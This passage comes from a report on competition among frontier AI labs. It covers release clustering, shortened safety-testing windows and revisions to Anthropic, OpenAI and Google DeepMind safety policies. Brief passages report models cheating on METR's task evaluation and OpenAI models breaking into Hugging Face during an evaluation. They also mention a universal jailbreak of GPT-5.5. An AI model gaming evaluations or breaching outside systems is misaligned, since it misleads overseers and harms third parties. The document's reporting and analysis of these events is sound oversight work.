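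| Anyone from the office | 48.4% | 43.3% |

Describing a group as "donors" made little difference to whether it got a meeting, but it did affect whom the group met. Groups described as donors met a member or chief of staff in 12.5% of offices, compared with 2.4% for other groups. Those percentages represent only eight and three offices, so the true gap could be anywhere from a few percentage points to about 20.

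None of the emails mentioned a past donation to the legislator. Staff may have hoped for future donations, or they may have assumed that donors knew more or cared more about the bill. Kalla and Broockman could not distinguish between these explanations. Donors' advantage may also depend on what they request. In 2019, city councils in five large states were no more likely to answer a public records request from a self-described political donor than from a frequent voter. But answering such a request is a legal duty and doesn't require a senior official to spend time in discussion.

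Better access did not visibly change policy in the congressional experiment. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. With so few signatures, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested a later step, in which lobbyists give legislators policy expertise. Its four experiments, with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, found no effect, so a meeting with a lobbyist is weak evidence that the lobbyist changed a vote. By contrast, in an experiment in Michigan, state legislators whose constituents contacted them about a bill were about 12 percentage points more likely to support it.

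Donations could matter more or less to AI companies than to CREDO's members. An executive can give far more than a typical local donor, and Kalla and Broockman expect large cheques to buy at least as much access as a few words in an email. But the head of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can probably get a meeting without donating. Donations may matter more to a smaller developer or a safety group that officials have not heard of.

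### Whether campaigns change votes

Super PACs try to influence who holds office, so their power depends partly on whether campaigns can persuade voters. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own to measure how contact such as mail, phone calls, home visits and advertising affects voters' choice of candidate.

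In the earlier experiments, contact in the last two months of a general election raised a candidate's support by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −0.29 to 0.55). At that average, a campaign that reached 100,000 people would gain about 130 votes. The researchers also ran nine experiments of their own with a canvassing organisation they advised without pay, and these too found an average effect of about zero.

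Kalla and Broockman argue that party loyalty leaves little room for persuasion late in a general election. By then, most voters have heard the main arguments and can rely on the party label. Contacting voters more than two months before the election seemed to gain about 2 points when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the gain had disappeared in the studies that measured it again later.

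Campaigns did better when party labels couldn't guide voters. In ballot measures, contact moved support by an average of 3.2 points. The estimate for primary elections was 4.5 points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4, so that evidence is much weaker.

Some well-funded campaigns can also find voters open to persuasion. The canvassing organisation ran experiments early in the 2016 election and used the results to choose which voters to visit. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and past experience, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman.

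An AI super PAC should therefore have a better chance of changing the result in a primary than in a general election. There is less evidence on television and online advertising, where super PACs can spend heavily, than on mail and home visits. These experiments also do not test whether money helps a candidate enter the race or whether the threat of spending frightens a sitting legislator.

### Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

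Company safety policies raise a different problem, because a company has an interest in what its safety reports conclude. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied a similar conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees, or $480, for an audit. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

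The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

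Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The auditors at these plants reported 7% of them above the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, while the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

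The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the central fund paid them. Those auditors had the same skills and character in both places, so their incentives must explain the difference.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Duflo and colleagues attribute those cuts to the fact that the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Those plants faced a greater risk of such penalties once the regulator could expect accurate reports.

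The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show that central payment alone would have worked. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could still bribe an auditor who was paid by someone else.

AI developers face a similar conflict of interest if they choose who evaluates their models. Even an unpaid evaluator may hesitate to publish findings that could end its access to the developer's models. A developer that writes its own risk report has even more control over the conclusions than the plants had. The Gujarat results suggest that someone other than the developer should choose the evaluator and that a second team should repeat some of the tests without warning.

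The checks would be harder to carry out on AI, however. Two engineers can measure the same chimney's emissions with the same method and compare the result with a legal limit, but evaluators have no agreed unit for how much a model would help someone build a weapon. Two competent teams could also get different answers because one was better at drawing out the model's abilities. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified evaluators whom companies will trust with unreleased models.

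Accurate reports also changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. A voluntary safety policy creates no similar power to enforce an outside evaluator's findings, so better evaluations might expose a dangerous model without stopping its release.

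## Releases, testing time and investment: the record of competition

In the online race, players were more likely to take a risk after their rival had just taken one. AI companies may respond to each other in the same way. The public evidence for this is in their launch dates, testing periods, prices and spending plans.

### Launches that come close together

Companies now release models so often that some launches will fall close together by chance. Together, ten leading developers have recently released about one model every four days, according to Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026). Leads have also become shorter. At the end of 2024, models that set a new benchmark record came about 147 days apart. That gap fell to 16 days by the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

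The table shows some of the rival launches that came closest together in time. Most dates come from *Timeline of AI and language models* for 2025 and from Evertune, which tracks changes to AI products, for 2026. SpaceXAI is another name for Musk's xAI, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models.

| Date | Launches | Time from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | xAI's Grok 3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | Under a month |
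| August 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5 | Under a month |
| November–December 2025 | Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | A few weeks |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Same day |
| 16–23 April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 7 days |
| 8–9 July 2026 | SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (wider release) | 1 day |
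| 21–24 July 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 3 days |
| 1–3 September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 2 days |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol | Same day |
| 12–13 October 2026 | Meta's Muse Wonder, Google's Gemini 4 Argon (wider release) | 1 day |

Analysts often attribute such clusters to rivalry. S&P Global (2026) wrote that Gemini 3 prompted the launches that followed it in late 2025, and the law firm Cravath (2026) linked the same-day launches of February 2026 to competition for software developers. Google's releases then sped up in the autumn. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that the model, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth in seven weeks.

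But a list of close launches leaves out the long gaps, such as the 26 days between GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether launches cluster more than they would by chance. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) measures how often each developer releases models, but it does not compare rivals' release dates.

A rough calculation suggests that the clusters are weak evidence by themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI each launched models on about a dozen days between February and October 2026, out of roughly 195 working days. If both had chosen their days at random, the chance of two or more shared days would have been about one in six. Four launches in three days, as in early September, could also happen by chance. If launches came at random and averaged one every four days, two or three of a year's overlapping three-day periods would be expected to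 contain four or more. A proper test would use a complete list of launches and allow for holidays and other dates that every company avoids.

Rivals can also launch together because the same outside event affected them. The newsletter codingwithroby (2026) counted five leading models that launched or returned between 1 and 16 July 2026. One was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which returned after a 19-day government suspension. Another was GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had limited to selected partners while officials reviewed its national security risks (Min, 2026, *OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI push new AI models*). Officials therefore strongly influenced the timing of two of the five.

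### Quick replies and a quiet August

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Anthropic released the stronger Claude Opus 5 eight days later. Eight days is too short to develop such a model, so Anthropic must have had it nearly ready. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that some commentators suspect US developers keep finished models in reserve to answer a rival, but no public evidence confirms it.

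If they do, a rival's launch mainly affects when a model comes out. That still matters for safety, because a company that brings a launch forward can save time only on the remaining work, which includes final testing.

According to *July 2026 AI Releases* (Sankrityayan, 2026), July was the busiest month yet for leading models. The two leaders then slowed their releases. Anthropic released no new model for 39 days after Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI took 56 days to follow the wider release of GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra. Some users grew so impatient for Astra that they tried to predict its launch with numerology, according to Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026). But the lull was not industry-wide, as Meta and Google both released updated models in August.

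In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) considered several explanations for the lull in releases. The companies might have been short of computing power, cutting their spending before selling shares, or trying to keep newcomers out. They might also have been worried by what their newest models could do, and OpenAI had said it was pausing some development for safety reasons. The White House was planning to vet leading models before release. Whatever the cause, the lull shows that the leaders do not always launch as fast as they can. It is weaker evidence that either would wait alone, because both were quiet at the same time.

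The lull ended when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI began opening access to GPT-6 Astra two days later, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported. Neither took a clear lead. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), Astra beat Fable 5.1 in most of OpenAI's own comparisons, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it trailed both Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 on Artificial Analysis's general index.

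### How long testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which quoted one current tester calling the change "reckless". When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

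Companies and testers have since published enough dates to check part of this account. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long outside testers had before launch. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen checked only some of it, so individual entries may contain errors.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
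| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
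| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

OpenAI was already using testing periods of a few days in September 2024, seven months before the newspaper's report. METR later had more time with GPT-5 than with o1-preview or GPT-4.5, so its access to OpenAI's models did not keep shrinking. But the table covers only outside tests whose length was published, so it does not show how long the companies' own staff spent testing, which the newspaper also covered.

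All these periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. But they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that failed, so they can more easily miss a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer testing may delay releases, which a company in a race wants to avoid.

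More testing time does not help much if testers have the wrong version. Google gave outside groups several weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), but they tested an early version rather than the one Google released. A company that wants testers to examine the finished model has to stop changing it and wait while they test it.

The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way around the model's safeguards that works on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly check the final safeguards.

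OpenAI's later statements describe stricter testing. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* quotes the company as saying that it had tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment check, which looks for signs that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Failing this check can block even internal use. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI added safety work during a period of intense competition. Neither account gives the number of days spent on testing.

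METR (2026), an outside tester, tried to estimate the longest task, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, could complete with a 50% success rate. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, and extra days of testing might not have solved the problem. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test results that OpenAI had shared.

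OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on its confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had not led it to change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Spending, revenue and the stock market

Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, going by the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of the money goes into data centres, which cost nearly as much idle as in use. The companies therefore want to have models that customers will pay to use by the time the data centres are ready.

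Fast revenue growth also makes it expensive to delay a release. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at about $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, each month of extra testing costs the company about $570 million in revenue. The company may not cut testing short as a result, but anyone who argues for another month has to justify losing that revenue.

In its amended stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its capability threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based mainly on what it expected from future models. This can interest investors, who may conclude that Anthropic will improve its products faster than its rivals. It can also worry safety staff, because the company's safety policy calls for stronger protections in response to such progress.

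In *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (Axios, 2026), an investment strategist says a company can succeed without the most capable and expensive model. If most investors agreed, companies would have less reason to fear falling slightly behind. But Anthropic and OpenAI depend far more on selling models than Google or Meta do, so they have more to lose by falling behind.

In the autumn of 2026, investors became more worried about AI spending. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported concerns about financing, returns on the spending and possible limits on data centre construction.

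Lower share prices make it harder to raise money for chips, which could slow the training of new models. They could also make a company hurry, because it needs revenue sooner to reassure its investors. Trout found that firms that fear going broke tend to be less careful. Anthropic is more exposed to that pressure than Google. It nevertheless announced its pause on new advanced models on 30 November, while AI shares were falling and it was preparing to sell its own. Investor pressure may still affect how long the pause lasts.

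### Cheap models from China

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, which means it published the trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing power could run the model. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs, which made investors doubt that AI would need so many chips. Shares in Nvidia, the main supplier, fell 17% between 24 and 27 January, according to Taboga.

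Kimi K3 put a different kind of pressure on US companies. Running Artificial Analysis's set of tests cost $2,437 on Kimi K3 and $3,443 on GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 was nowhere near as cheap as R1 had been. Taboga found the largest share-price falls at other Chinese developers, including 35% at Zhipu AI. Investors seem to have thought that the companies most at risk were those selling similar models without a large customer base. Taboga warns, however, that company earnings and war news also moved share prices in those days.

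US developers have lost market share even as use of their models has grown. Taboga used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can choose among many developers' models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the share of use going to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but total use of those models grew nearly fortyfold. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the loss of share among businesses with long contracts is probably smaller.

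Price competition could encourage speed because a company can charge more only while its model is clearly better. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed model in December 2026. If Chinese developers would catch up on the same date whatever US companies did, a month of extra testing would shorten the time a US company could charge a premium by a third.

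Delaying a release puts a US developer at less of a disadvantage if Chinese developers catch up by copying. They cannot copy a model's answers until they have access to it, so a later launch also delays them to the extent that their progress depends on copying. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers for training. Moonshot neither confirmed nor denied this.

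Competition from cheaper rivals could also encourage US companies to take more care. Taboga argues that customers pay these companies for reliable service, contracts and trust as well as for the model itself. A company that can't offer the lowest price has a reason to protect its reputation, at least against failures that its customers would notice.

### What experts say when asked

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

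Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5, with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments continued as they were (95% interval 12.0 to 21.6). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical and cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate fell to about 7%. This was proportionally more than the fall for dangerous capabilities, from 21.5% to about 12%. The experts may think that competition is easier to manage, but Saeri and colleagues did not tell them which countermeasures to imagine, so each may have had a different plan in mind.

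The exact percentages should be read with caution because people who study AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and the participants were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most common answers.

The survey does not show which pressure on US developers is strongest either. Its definition of competitive dynamics includes races between states, and experts were not asked to compare competition with company safety policies or political spending. Saeri and colleagues also argue that competition gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules. If they are right, some of the harm experts attribute to competition would come through politics.

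### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

The clearest sign that a race may have shortened a safety test comes from 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, compared with eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 ten weeks earlier. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Apollo did assess a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, according to its *Scheming research* page.

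But the US government's testing centre had a week to test Opus 4.5 and a week to test Opus 4.6, so not every tester lost time. No public record shows whether Anthropic chose the date because of OpenAI's launch, or whether the UK institute would otherwise have had longer. Stronger evidence would be an internal plan for a longer test and a later launch, and a decision to shorten the test and launch earlier after Anthropic learned OpenAI's date. Even that would not show that Anthropic did less safety work overall, because its own staff could have done more testing before the outside testers began.

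## What the safety policies promise and how the promises changed

One purpose of a frontier safety policy is to decide in advance what a company will do about a dangerous model, before a launch date or a rival's announcement can influence the decision. The published texts are good evidence of what each company was willing to promise, and comparing versions shows which promises it later withdrew.

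### The original if-then design

Anthropic based its first RSP on if-then commitments, which required the company to have certain protections in place if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability. A model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon required the filters and security measures that Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). If the required protections were not ready, the company was supposed to pause development and release until they were.

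The possibility of a pause gave managers a reason to follow the other rules. For example, a missing filter could delay a product, so it made sense to fund the filter early. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better filters, and the company activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

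But Anthropic also decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and deciding that one had could be very expensive. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that the company came to think this gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed.

The first version of Anthropic's policy also made an exception to the promise to pause. The company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

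### Gradual loosening, 2024 to 2025

Version 2.0, from October 2024, broadened the exception. Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate the danger.

The same version replaced a fixed set of tests with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also raised the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a promise to design the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

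Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month as the ASL-3 protections. It removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model, from the list of attackers those protections had to stop. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around the filters, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic changed the standard days before having to meet it, which invites suspicion that it could not have met the old one.

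Some changes made the policy stricter. Version 2.0 added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and version 2.1 split that threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from a model pursuing its own goals.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this lower threshold, but admitted that it was getting harder to rule that out with confidence. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it issued a new policy without that threshold.

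### Version 3.0 and its amendments

Anthropic had described its old policy as a "public commitment" not to train or release models able to cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate protections. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that language. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

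Anthropic's own plans still include the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It now only recommends to the industry that developers have security strong enough to stop most state-backed hackers from stealing a model, and that they make a strong argument for safety once AI can greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic did not weaken any protection it already had, as Williams and Freund emphasise, but it gave up its promise to add much stronger ones on its own.

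In return, it promised the regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will grade its own progress. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as the outside hackers it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early.

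Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. Some amendments strengthened outside checks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Others reduced what staff see. The full text of each report used to go to all employees with regular clearance, but the company now only has to show it to 200.

The most important amendments redefined the threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a company's models cross this threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. For example, suppose developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the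 pace would mean making two years' gains, 9 × 9 = 81 times, in one year.

The July amendment dealt with a harder case, in which AI keeps progress from slowing. For example, progress might have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI's help, while AI tools kept it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the pace, because two years of threefold gains also make a ninefold gain. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the pace must also be double the fastest sustained before AI contributed much to research. It reasons that steady progress, even with a lot of help from AI, need not lead to runaway acceleration.

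This made the threshold harder to meet, but Anthropic still declared in November that it had met the threshold. That is some evidence against the theory that the company rewrites its definitions to avoid ever meeting them. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December 2026.

### When rivals' conduct changes the duty

The competitor clauses are in an appendix to the policy, "Appendix A: Commitments Related to Competitors". Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. There are three situations in which a rival's conduct gives Anthropic a duty:

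- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes its lead is significant.
- **Every close rival is careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, it must match or exceed their overall protection. It must delay until it does.
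- **One rival has a better protection.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to do as well. It does not have to delay a model for this.

The duty to delay does not apply when rivals are close and at least one of them is careless. This situation is likely in a race between several companies, and it is also when holding back would put a company at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the clauses do not cover, and since April the policy has stated explicitly that it may. Anthropic could therefore announce its November pause without relying on any of these clauses.

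The policy also favours going ahead when Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors. The first two duties apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about them, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Under version 2.0, strong protections were the default and Anthropic needed a reason to lower them. Williams and Freund consider this reversal one of the main changes.

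A delay under the first clause also tends to end as competitors catch up. If Anthropic stopped with a six-month lead, it might have no significant lead after six months, whether or not it had made the model safe. The clause could provide valuable time for safety work, but only as much as the company's lead.

It is unclear whether these clauses already apply. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic met the research threshold on the basis of expected progress, one day after judging that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. The clauses also cover models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but the company has not said which future models it had in mind or when it expects them.

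### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that the danger depends on what the whole industry does. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In Gan's model, one company slowing down reduced the risk, so Anthropic's argument also depends on its rivals being considerably less careful.

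Anthropic also found that thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain evidence persuaded few people.

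Some of the protections may also be impossible for any one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest of RAND's five security levels, meant to stop the most capable governments, was not currently possible. Anthropic could have made its own higher levels easy to reach, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

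Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They argue that if Anthropic had left the promise in its policy and used the exception, it would have had an incentive to play down how much its own models added to the risk. They also value the new risk reports because these cover models used inside the company, which can be dangerous before release.

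But they think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a believable warning because it would have hurt the company, and that it might have led governments to act. A report that admits a high risk and justifies the release anyway will not have the same effect. They also think Anthropic could have made other promises that it could keep whatever others did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. And if only regulation can solve the problem, they say, the company should campaign for it harder than it has.

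Another complaint is that Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was binding. In October 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger published *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*, an essay presenting such policies as a practical way to get a pause. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and did not correct it.

One reply is that the exception was in the text all along. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, called the old commitments "implied", but he acknowledged that moving away from them was the biggest change in the new version. The exception shows that the promise was never absolute, but that does not resolve the complaint, which is about what employees and the public had been led to expect. Anthropic also did not rely on the exception. It conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, with careless developers overtaking one that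 had paused, had not yet happened, and it withdrew the promise because it expected that situation to arise.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a trial version of its framework in December 2023. OpenAI would use it to rate models from low to critical on four kinds of danger. The company promised not to release a model that still rated above medium once protections were in place, and to stop developing one that still rated critical.

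In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this policy with a version that has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate protections before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI removed persuasion, one of the original four dangers, and left it to other policies.

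The 2025 version also added a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than that developer.

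This clause can only loosen OpenAI's duties, while Anthropic's clause starts from weaker duties and can only add to them. But OpenAI's clause sets a minimum standard, requires a public announcement, and applies only after a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic has no general duty to delay unless it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful, even if they have done nothing wrong.

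In 2026, OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold for the first time. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra, later called GPT-6 Astra, might meet the threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

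The 2025 framework had no finished list of protections for this level. OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified them, so how much it had committed to depended on the standard it would later write. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In the breach, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation.

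Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their rules as their models approached the thresholds. They may have learned what a sensible rule would be only once they had a real model to apply it to. But that is also when a company is under the most commercial pressure, and deciding in advance was supposed to keep that pressure from shaping the rules.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. In the first version, if a model came close to a level before the protections were ready, the company would pause further development or release, or take other steps to keep the model from crossing the level unprotected.

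In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It argued that securing one company's models does little good if equally dangerous models elsewhere are easy to steal. Anthropic divided its policy along similar lines a year later. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not specify what a rival would have to do, or require a public announcement before using the exception.

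The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning AI that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed a similar danger from its own policy five months earlier. The new version also extended Google DeepMind's safety reviews to some large-scale uses of advanced models inside the company.

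| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025 version) | Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
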